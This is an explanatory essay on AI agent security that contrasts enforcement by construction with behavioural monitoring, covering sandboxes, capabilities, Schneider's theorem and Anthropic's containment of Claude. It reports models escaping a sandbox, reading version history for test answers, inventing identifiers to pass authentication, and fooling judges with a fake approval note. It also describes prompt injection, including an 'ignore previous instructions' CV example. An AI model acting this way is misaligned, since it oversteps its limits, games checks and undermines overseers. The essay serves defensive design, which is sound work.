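# Which safety properties of AI agents can be enforced by construction rather than by monitoring

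## Two ways to keep an agent from doing harm

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or an email account. Companies give agents access to source code, customer records and internal services so that they can do useful work, but this access also determines how much damage a mistake or an attack can do. Developers can limit that damage in two ways. The first, enforcement by construction, is to build the agent's surroundings so that a forbidden action cannot take effect, whatever the model outputs. The second, behavioural detection, which misses some cases, is to have a person or another model judge from the agent's behaviour whether something is going wrong, and step in if it is.

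Construction is better than monitoring for some requirements, but engineers can only build in a rule that they can state exactly. Much of what people want from an agent, such as "don't share anything sensitive", can't be stated that way. Researchers studying untrusted programs have worked for some fifty years on which requirements can be built in and which have to be left to monitoring, and most of that work predates language models.

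### The agent loop and the sources of harm

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model returns a final answer. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

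The model only produces text. An ordinary program has to act on that text before anything changes on a disk or in a mailbox, and an engineer can put a check into that program. But the loop is vulnerable, because whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, a stranger's email or a file, goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions.

Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks into three kinds. First, a user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or because they don't understand the command. Second, the model may do something harmful that nobody requested. Anthropic's Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have looked through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Third, an outsider may attack the agent through the tools, files and networks it uses. In Anthropic's experience, better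 models make fewer errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so improving the model doesn't simply reduce the second risk.

An outsider usually attacks by prompt injection, text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with queries that keep supplied data in a separate slot, so the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the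 text so far, including both the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's hidden line. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do.

Training has made the attacks much harder, though. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded, succeed roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure matters more because attackers retry. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, this is about 10% for a hundred attempts and 63% for a thousand. The formula is only a rough guide, since real attempts are not independent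 (a defence that stops one wording will often stop the next). Still, retrying is why a miss rate that looks negligible for accidents can be far too high against an adversary.

### A private file and an email account

Suppose an agent handles a user's correspondence and has access to a folder containing a private medical letter. The agent must not email the letter to anyone.

With detection, a second model reads each outgoing message and judges whether it reveals the letter's contents. It will probably catch the letter sent as a plain attachment. It may miss a paraphrase, or two details from the letter in an otherwise ordinary reply, and it will hold up some harmless messages. For comparison, Anthropic's automatic approval system for its coding agent, Claude Code, catches roughly 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviours before they take effect. A person can approve every message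 instead, but people who see many such requests pay less attention to each. Logs don't help much afterwards because, as Anthropic points out, they show a successful, authorised call even when an injected instruction steered the agent into sending data out.

A builder can keep the letter out of any folder the agent can open, leave out the email tool, or let the agent write messages but have the harness deliver them only to the user's own address. None of these measures depends on why the agent tried to send the letter, so each works equally well against a careless user, a misbehaving model and an injected instruction. But they can also block things the user might well want. For example, an agent that cannot open the letter cannot summarise it for the user's doctor. Builders still use detection largely because it tries to stop harmful actions while allowing legitimate ones.

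To deliver mail only to the user's address, the harness needs a component that inspects every outgoing message and allows or refuses it. Security engineers call this a reference monitor. It counts as construction, even though it monitors what the agent does, because it applies a fixed rule to something it can read exactly, the recipient's address. A classifier placed at the same point, with the same power to block, would be detection if it estimated whether the user intended the message.

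*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls models in this role "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". The problem is partly randomness, but even a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can give the wrong one when an attacker changes the input slightly. More fundamentally, there is no formal specification of what the judging model should allow after a given history, so it cannot be proved correct.

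Some designs are close to the boundary between enforcement by construction and monitoring. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "confidential" is enforcement by construction, but its guarantee is nearly worthless because a message can reveal confidential information without using the word. In another design, a model drafts the list of permitted recipients for each task and a fixed monitor enforces it. The monitor enforces the list just as strictly as the filter enforces its rule, but the quality of the list depends on the model's judgement.

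A US government catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a reference monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested. With agents, much of the trouble comes from the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. For example, Bolin mentions that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

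### Four families of mechanism

**Sandboxes** restrict what a running program can reach. A program must ask the operating system to do anything beyond pure computation, such as opening a file or contacting another machine, and a sandbox checks those requests against rules. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, gives the example of a program that may open files only for reading, and only if they are under the user's home directory and have names ending in ".txt". Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code similarly describes isolation as limits on what a session can read, write and reach on the network. For the medical letter, the rule would leave the folder out of what the agent can reach.

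Enforcing such rules is harder than writing them. Krzyzanowski describes Janus, an early sandbox from Berkeley in which a separate monitoring program approved or refused each request the sandboxed program made to the operating system. The monitor had to keep its own copy of the system's state, including which directory the sandboxed program was in and which files it had open. Whenever that copy was wrong, the monitor based its decisions on incorrect information. The situation could also change after the monitor checked a request but before the operating system acted on it. Later designs moved the check into the operating system.

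**Object capabilities** tie permission to the reference a program uses. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. (The word does not refer here to what a model is able to do.) The classic argument for the design comes from an accident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had given its compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

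The compiler was a deputy for two parties, with some authority from the user and some from the system's operators, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Hardy considers the obvious repairs. Blocking the name of the billing file leaves the directory's other sensitive files exposed, while blocking the whole directory breaks legitimate uses. The staff added a command for switching between the two authorities, but then found programs that needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

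Capabilities avoid this form of the problem. The compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for wherever the debugging output should go. The user has no capability for the billing file and so cannot pass one on. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a Unix version in which a launcher with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and hands the compiler a descriptor, a number that stands for the open file and that a program cannot obtain by guessing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from permission lists, although readers sometimes take them for a mere rearrangement of those lists.

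An agent with access to a mailbox is a deputy of this kind, since it holds the user's authority and reads text from strangers. It is a worse deputy than Hardy's compiler, which could have declared which authority it meant to use if it had been given a way to. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks no repair will change that. A designer can still limit the authority available for a confused model to misuse. An agent whose only email capability is "reply in this thread" cannot write to anyone outside the thread, even if an attacker has misled it. David C also cites a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has.

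**Information-flow control** restricts what an agent can do with data after reading it, whereas a sandbox controls only whether the agent can read it. Information-flow systems label data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and check the labels before the data leaves or influences an action. Opening a private letter would mark the agent's session as private, and the mail gateway would then block messages from that session to outsiders, even if the text no longer resembled the letter. The FLOWSH system works out how labels combine when a shell command reads several files. Labels are harder to track through a language model because it mixes everything in its prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that, for now, one can only assume the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs, so after a few documents every output has every label and the labels no longer distinguish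 one output from another.

Labels for trustworthiness work in the opposite direction, keeping untrusted text from steering the agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper whose guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one of the paper's patterns, an agent asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe" fixes its plan, to read the calendar and then email John Doe, before it sees any calendar entry. A malicious entry can still corrupt the body of the email but cannot change the recipient.

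**Type checking** checks a program before it runs. In many programming languages, each value has a type that limits what the program may do with it, and a checker rejects any program that breaks those limits. Suppose an agent acts by writing small programs in a language where text from the medical folder has the type "private" and the function that sends email accepts only "public" text. A program that passes a letter from that folder to the email function would never start. Java has long used a check of this sort on downloaded code, looking for illegal data conversions and forged pointers before running it. But after more than twenty years of bug fixes, Krzyzanowski could only hope that the truly dangerous flaws were gone. He also notes that Java programs can call libraries in other languages, which bypass Java's sandbox altogether.

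### The confinement problem

Suppose the agent has to read the letter, say to fill in an insurance form, but must not pass its contents on. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, posed the general version, in which a customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot transmit the data to the program's owner. Lampson noticed that a leak, unlike a wrong result, will generally leave the customer no evidence that anything went wrong. That is a strong reason to want secrecy enforced by construction.

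Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. In storage channels, the program writes somewhere that its owner can later read. This includes places not usually thought of as storage, such as the lock on a file, which another program can check to see whether it is open or closed. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, whose amount can encode information. Covert channels use something not meant for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program can detect the pattern from changes in the system's speed.

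A channel that can show *N* different outcomes carries at most log₂ *N* bits per use, so a bill with 1,024 possible amounts can leak up to ten bits. Noise slows a covert channel without closing it, because a suitable code gets the message through as long as the program has any effect on the system. How much a slow channel matters depends on the secret. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in about two minutes, while a gigabyte of data takes some 250 years.

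Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would prevent all of this, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. Under his workable rules, a confined program can call only programs that are trusted or also confined, and the customer decides in advance what goes into the remaining channels. The trusted supervisor (the core of the operating system) then has to make the program conform to those choices, if necessary by slowing it down. A customer willing to accept some leakage can instead settle for a cap on each channel's capacity. Lampson conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

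Legitimate channels are the bigger worry for agents. The bill in Lampson's example could be cut down to a few bits, but an agent allowed to write a paragraph of English to an outsider can leak hundreds of bits per message, and the secret is hard to tell apart from the legitimate content.

### What a guarantee rests on

Guarantees of this kind hold only while certain parts of the system work correctly. Security researchers call these parts the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in it the operating system, the sandbox, the reference monitor, the policy and, where a system uses labels, the machinery that tracks them. The paper excludes the model and treats it as a possible attacker of the trusted parts. A short list of trusted parts is valuable because the agent can probe each one for mistakes.

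The policy can be wrong even when all the software works correctly. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had put a common network-diagnostic command on the list of commands that didn't need approval. That command triggers an address lookup, which could leak a secret. The approval mechanism applied the list correctly. Proving that it did so would not have revealed the mistake, because the proof would have taken the list as given.

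To judge any claim of enforcement, readers therefore need to know exactly what it guarantees, what people must trust for it to hold, and what the agent can still do within the rules. Suppose the correspondence agent can send mail only to five approved addresses. The guarantee is that the mail gateway sends no message to any other address. This is a safety property, which means that any violation could be identified at a definite point in a single run. It is much weaker than keeping the letter private, which is closer to noninterference, the requirement that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. People have to trust the gateway, the operating system beneath it, and whoever chose the five addresses, and they have to assume that mail has no other way out. Within the rules, the agent can still send the letter to the wrong one of the five addresses, delete it, or copy it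 into a calendar invitation if nobody routed invitations through the gateway.

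## Schneider's theorem on which rules can be enforced while a program runs

A component that checks one message at a time, such as a mail gateway, can exactly enforce "send only to these five addresses" but not "keep the letter private". Fred Schneider gave the general reason in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered mechanisms that follow a program step by step as it runs and halt it if its next step would break a rule. Most firewalls, reference monitors and operating-system kernels work this way. Such a mechanism can use only the steps so far and the next one, not what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that every rule it can enforce is therefore a safety property in the technical sense.

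The theorem only sets an upper limit. Some safety properties are out of reach too, including several that people might want for agents.

### Runs, properties and bad prefixes

A run is the finite or infinite sequence of steps that a program takes. For an agent, the steps could be its tool calls. Schneider represents a program by the set of all runs it could produce, and defines a security policy as any condition on that set. He kept the definition broad so that the theorem would not hold merely because he had excluded awkward policies.

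Three restrictions follow from how a monitor works. First, the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails on its own, because the monitor has access only to the current run. Schneider calls such a policy a property. Second, if a partial run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too. The program might stop at any moment, making the partial run final, so a monitor can't allow a violation that a later step might repair. Third, a run that fails must do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act.

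*Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, includes a rule that fails the requirement that violations be permanent. Under the rule, a program must copy to a secret channel whatever it outputs on a public one. Between the output and the copy, the run breaks the rule, but the copy would repair it. If the rule instead requires the copy first, a public output with no earlier copy is a permanent violation, and a monitor can refuse it. An engineer who wants a log of every email an agent sends should likewise require the log entry before the email.

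A property that meets these conditions is a safety property. In symbols, *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ that is not in *P*,

∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

where σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ, and τ for any continuation. Those first *i* steps are a bad prefix: once a run has begun that way, nothing can bring it back within the rule. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe the "bad thing" in such a rule as finitely observable and irremediable. An email to a forbidden address is both, since it happens at a definite step and the sender can't unsend it.

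Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets a response. Any finite run can be extended into one that satisfies the property, so a liveness property has no bad prefixes. However long a request has waited, the response could still come, so a monitor never has grounds to halt the program, and halting it would prevent the response. Bowen Alpern and Schneider had earlier proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. "Migrate the records without touching the billing table" combines the liveness property that the records are eventually migrated with the safety property that the billing table is never touched, and a halting monitor can enforce only the safety property.

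### A monitor with two states

Schneider writes enforceable rules as security automata. Each automaton has a set of states and a list of transitions, which give the next state for each permitted step. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and halts the program if it is about to take a step for which the automaton's current state has no transition.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A version for an agent with access to a secret folder needs two states, *unread* and *read*, and starts in *unread*.

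| Current state | Agent reads a secret file | Agent sends to the network | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *unread* | move to *read* | stay in *unread* | stay in *unread* |
| *read* | stay in *read* | no transition, so halt | stay in *read* |

Suppose the agent has to fill in an insurance form using information from the medical letter. In one run it downloads the blank form, reads the letter, and fills in the form on the user's disk. The download counts as a send, because requesting a web page transmits data, but the automaton is still in *unread* and allows it. Reading the letter moves the automaton to *read*. Writing to the disk is neither a secret read nor a send, so the run finishes normally.

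In another run the agent reads the letter first and then tries to download the form. The automaton is now in the *read* state, which has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the agent at its second step. Both runs attempt the same work, and the request for a blank form would have revealed nothing about the letter.

A real harness would usually refuse the download and let the agent carry on. Schneider found that this option doesn't enlarge the set of rules a monitor can enforce. But it lets the agent try something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, reports that models have made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one.

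The guarantee therefore depends on what the rule counts as a send. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some deep in the system, and that the rule's author has to find them all. The developers of Claude Code missed one when they approved the network-diagnostic command. The automaton also needs protection from the agent, which could otherwise set the state back to *unread*.

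Engineers can at least write such rules separately, as one automaton each, and enforce them all by running the automata side by side and having the monitor stop any step that one of them rejects. The collection still gets complicated. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents whose benchmark policy has 24 rules, seven of them for protecting secrets, plus numerous lists of exceptions. To look for mistakes, the engine's developers name a bad state and ask whether any sequence of permitted actions leads there. A language model either writes a proof that none does, which the proof checker Lean then verifies, or proposes a sequence that might. This can catch rules that interact badly, but not a way of sending data that the policy never mentions.

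### Why secrecy involves more than one run

Suppose an agent reads the medical letter and then writes to the user's dentist, "Could we move the appointment to Thursday?" One agent might write this whatever the letter said. Another might write "Thursday" if the letter reports a positive test and "Friday" if it doesn't, so that anyone who knows the code learns the result. When the test is positive, the two agents produce identical runs and differ only in what they would have done with a different letter.

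A monitor that observes only the run must treat both agents alike, so it either lets one agent's leak through or blocks the other's harmless message. Better inspection of the text can't help, because the text is the same in both cases. Noninterference falls outside Schneider's class because it isn't a property of single runs.

Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. They give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A system with only the runs that output the secret bit would leak it, although all those runs were also runs of the original. Removing runs can never break a safety property, which makes halting a program a dependable way to enforce one. With secrecy, halting some runs and letting others continue can create a leak.

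Some versions of noninterference can still be refuted by two finite runs with the same public inputs and different public outputs. To prove that a program satisfies such a version, if the program is simple enough to analyse, an analyst can treat two copies of it as one larger program. The analyst gives the copies the same public inputs and different secrets, and proves that their public outputs always match, which is an ordinary safety property of the combined program. Running an agent twice with two different letters is a much weaker check, because it covers only one pair of secrets out of an enormous number. A language model's random sampling could also make the outputs differ when nothing has leaked.

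Because of the theorem, monitors meant to prevent leaks have to enforce a policy stricter than the absence of information flow. Schneider notes in a footnote that such a policy implies the absence of information flow but isn't equivalent to it. For example, a monitor can enforce "no send after reading a secret file". Messages sent before the agent opens the letter can't depend on its contents, and the agent can't send any afterwards. An outsider might still learn something from the halt itself or from timing, which are covert channels of the kind Lampson described. The rule also blocks harmless actions after the agent has read the letter, such as downloading the blank form or sending an unrelated note to the dentist.

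Any enforceable rule for secrecy also blocks some legitimate runs, and careful engineering can reduce this over-blocking but not remove it. Making the rule stricter always preserves the guarantee, but Schneider warns that in the extreme case the rule forbids every run. A rule's usefulness therefore depends on how much legitimate work it blocks, which the FLOWSH paper measured for shell commands.

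### Editing actions, and events nobody can stop

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged. They proved that, by these standards, monitors that can only halt a program can enforce exactly the safety properties that a computer can check and that a program satisfies by doing nothing.

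An edit automaton can halt a program, suppress its actions, or insert new ones. It can hold actions back while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence is valid. For example, a halting monitor can't enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit, because this is a liveness property. An edit automaton can enforce it by withholding every action until the program performs the audit, then releasing them all. If the audit never happens, none of the program's actions take effect.

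The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so a monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release what it has held. Every safety property belongs to this class, as do some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. The rule "close every file you open" does not belong, because a program could open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on for ever. It would eventually close every file, but after it opened the first, at least one would always be open.

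The technique is practical for an agent that edits source code, because the harness can keep the changes in a separate copy of the project and merge them only when the tests pass. Email is harder, as Ligatti and colleagues pointed out, because a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and only then decide whether to send the message. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) turns this into a theorem about agents. It proves that a gate that must allow or refuse each irreversible action on the spot can enforce only safety properties, which is strictly less than an edit automaton can enforce. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can enforce this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but the gate can't, because nothing forces the confirmation to follow once a payment has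 gone through.

The properties a builder can enforce therefore depend partly on the agent's tools. For example, a monitor can withdraw an email if the mail tool holds it in an outbox for ten minutes before sending it, but not if the tool sends it immediately.

Schneider noticed that no monitor can enforce a time limit such as "no one waits more than a given number of seconds for a resource", even though it is a safety property. The bad prefix ends with the clock passing the limit, and halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce the rule, because a halted program takes no more steps.

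Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can refuse logins until that time has passed. The monitor can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, because if the delivery doesn't happen, it can only observe that the deadline has passed.

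Their theorem shows that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold: doing nothing complies with the rule, an algorithm can tell whether a partial run still has a compliant continuation, and every violation results from a step the monitor could have prevented. An algorithm can also decide whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is written as a finite-state automaton, but no algorithm can decide this for all rules written as automata with an unlimited stack.

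An enforcement mechanism can observe but not prevent many of the events around an agent, such as an incoming email, a change on a website or a user withdrawing permission. It can enforce "Send nothing after the customer withdraws consent" because it can block the send. But if customers can change their minds, it can't enforce "Never hold data about a customer who hasn't consented", because the withdrawal breaks the rule before the agent can delete anything. A builder who needs that guarantee has to choose a stricter rule, such as never storing customer data.

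### Checking or changing the program before it runs

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static analysis, such as type checking, which accepts or rejects a program before it starts. A monitor works with one run, but static analysis uses the program's text, which contains information about all possible runs. Static analysis can therefore check what the program would do with every possible secret and establish that information doesn't flow from one place to another, which a monitor can't do without the program's text.

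A static check must finish and give an answer for every program. Static analysis can exactly enforce "halts within 100 steps", since a checker can simulate that many steps on every relevant input. It can't exactly enforce "eventually halts", because that would require solving the halting problem. A checker could accept only programs that halt within 100 steps, but it would then reject programs that halt later. Static checks therefore over-block too, but because some properties of programs are undecidable rather than because a single run provides too little information.

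Monitors can enforce some rules that static checks can't. No static check can decide for every program whether it will ever write to a disk's boot sector, but a monitor can stop a program when it is about to do so. Hamlen and colleagues showed that a monitor with access to the program's text can also enforce anything a static check can, by performing the check as soon as the program loads. Checking beforehand is still useful in practice because it doesn't slow the program down or leave half-finished work to undo, whereas a monitor might halt an agent in the middle of moving a database.

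A monitor can also get its evidence too late. In an example from the same paper, a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back, so it relies on the program to report when it has finished. The monitor can detect a false report only when the program uses the resource again, and by then the service may have lent it to someone else. The same problem arises when an agent reports that it has deleted its copy of a password.

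Hamlen and colleagues also studied mechanisms that change a program before running it, which make secrecy enforceable again. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this rule, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. Rewriting the program so that its directory listings omit the file does enforce it. The program can then no longer react to the file, and if it would have ignored the file anyway, its behaviour doesn't change. Nobody has to work out beforehand whether the original program would have broken the rule.

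A builder can also keep the medical letter secret by leaving it out of every folder the agent can open. If the letter's contents can't reach the agent by another route, the agent's messages can't depend on them, so noninterference holds for that letter whatever the model does. Withholding the letter is compatible with Schneider's theorem, which rules out enforcing secrecy by inspecting what an agent does after it has learned the secret.

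Static analysis is less useful for the language model itself, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, than for the short programs that some agents write.

### Three rules for an agent

"Never write outside this folder" is among the easiest rules to enforce. Every violation occurs at a particular write, which the harness can refuse, and the monitor needs no memory of earlier steps. The monitor can be both sound and transparent, so the agent can still do everything it is allowed to do. But the monitor must check where each write will end up, since a link inside the folder may lead elsewhere, and every tool that can write must go through it. Rules that need some memory can be enforced just as exactly. Ray shows how to enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient with one counter per recipient and a trusted clock.

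"Always finish the task" is a liveness property, and no mechanism that only refuses actions can enforce it. A monitor that can only halt the program can't even enforce "run the tests before stopping", because halting an agent that hasn't run them breaks the rule. A harness can prevent the agent from stopping early by rejecting the model's final answer and querying it again until the tests pass, but they may never pass. Adding a deadline doesn't make the rule enforceable, because the harness can't stop time from passing. The harness can instead enforce a rule that none of the work takes effect until it passes the tests. This rule assumes that passing the tests is what the user meant by finishing, which a monitor can't check.

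The rule "never reveal a secret" has to be replaced with a stricter one, such as withholding the secret from the agent or cutting off the network once the agent has read it. Builders who find both too restrictive usually use a judge instead, which means relying on behavioural detection. One of Ray's example policies, never to email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, needs such a judge, so the guarantee is replaced by a trade-off between missing leaks and blocking harmless messages.

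Ray measured that trade-off on a related task, in which 23 judges had to distinguish 97 ordinary user requests from 35 attacker instructions. When Ray set the judges' thresholds to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge blocked everything, because with only 17 or 18 attacks to calibrate on, the method can't guarantee a rate that low even for a perfect judge. With the limit at 10%, one judge, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. Ray also added a short note to the attacker instructions claiming that an administrator had approved them. For eight of the eleven judges in that test, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

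## How Anthropic contains Claude in three products

Anthropic combines built-in limits with detection in its own products. Its May 2026 account describes these limits in detail and reports several failures. Willison (2026) praised the account, having often complained that sandbox makers document their products too poorly for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

The account covers claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code; Claude Code, which works on a programmer's own computer; and Claude Cowork, which does office work with a folder of the user's files. Anthropic chose a different boundary for each, based on what Claude needs to access and whether the typical user could recognise a dangerous command.

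### Three boundaries

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container has its own files but usually shares its host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. Anthropic uses gVisor, which keeps the code away from the real kernel by handling most of the code's requests in a separate program. Each session's files disappear when the session ends.

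The code that Claude runs in the container can't damage the user's computer, because it never runs on that computer. The container mainly protects Anthropic's servers, and each customer's data from other customers. In exchange, Claude has no lasting workspace and can't open files on the user's computer. The container limits only the code that Claude runs, so if the user connects a mailbox, Claude can act there with whatever permissions the connection gives it.

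Claude Code would be of little use without access to the user's files, shell and network. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users tired of the permission prompts within weeks, so Anthropic added a sandbox based on controls the operating system already provides (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). By default, a command in the sandbox can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder and can't use the network. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. Traffic to the outside has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards it only to approved domains.

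Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox in October 2025, explains why the sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys. Without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

The sandbox guarantees that a command running inside it can't write outside the project folder or contact an unapproved domain. But a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click on "approve" can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

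The first version of Cowork had no such process. Claude ran inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and running programs. A hypervisor, the software that runs VMs, kept it separate from the user's real computer (the host). Cowork made the user's chosen folder and a folder of Claude's settings available inside the VM, and nothing outside the VM could grant Claude an exception. Anthropic thought this necessary because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, so asking them to approve each one would do little to protect them.

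Anthropic intended the VM to ensure that even a misaligned or hijacked Claude could damage only the chosen folder. Because that can still be a lot of damage, Cowork also offers read-only folders and folders in which Claude can change files but not delete them. Any outside service the user connects extends Claude's reach beyond the folder.

### Credentials kept outside

Passwords, keys and access tokens are attractive targets because whoever copies one can use it from another computer, often long after the agent has stopped. The best protection is to keep them out of the sandbox where the agent's code runs. Code in the sandbox can send out only what it can read or work out, and it can't work out a long random token, so it can't steal one that never enters the sandbox.

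The agent may still need a credential for some tasks, such as uploading code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects. The version of Claude Code that runs in Anthropic's cloud uses a proxy for this. The version-control program in the sandbox sends the proxy its request with a limited credential made for the purpose. The proxy checks that credential and the request's contents, including whether the upload goes to the branch (a separate line of work within the project) set for the session. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

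The proxy doesn't have to check whether outgoing text reveals the token, which no monitor could do reliably. As long as neither the proxy nor GitHub includes the token in a reply, replacing it with another valid token would change nothing inside the sandbox, so noninterference holds for the token. But a hijacked agent can still misuse the access that the token gives. For example, it can upload harmful code to the permitted branch, and the proxy will attach the real token to that request too. The agent is therefore still a confused deputy, though it has less authority to misuse.

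Cowork's original design kept the user's credentials in the host's password store and gave the VM a limited token for each session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own credentials. The local Claude Code sandbox offers weaker protection by default. Developers' machines often hold credentials in ordinary files, and the sandbox lets the agent read them, so only the network limit stops the agent from sending them out. Users can add a rule that blocks access to those files.

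### What people catch

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported 97%. People could approve this many prompts and still be reading them, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to give individual commands less thought.

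An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. None of their own work was at stake, so people may be more careful with their own files. The decline over a session still fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

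Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

The sandbox reduces the problem by letting Claude work freely inside a boundary, so the user mainly has to decide about requests to cross it. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut permission prompts by 84%. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because users must configure each new ability and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation.

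### What the classifier catches

Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, itself a Claude model, that reviews actions before they take effect. Some actions skip the review, including reading files and editing files inside the project. For the rest, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, where injected instructions usually are.

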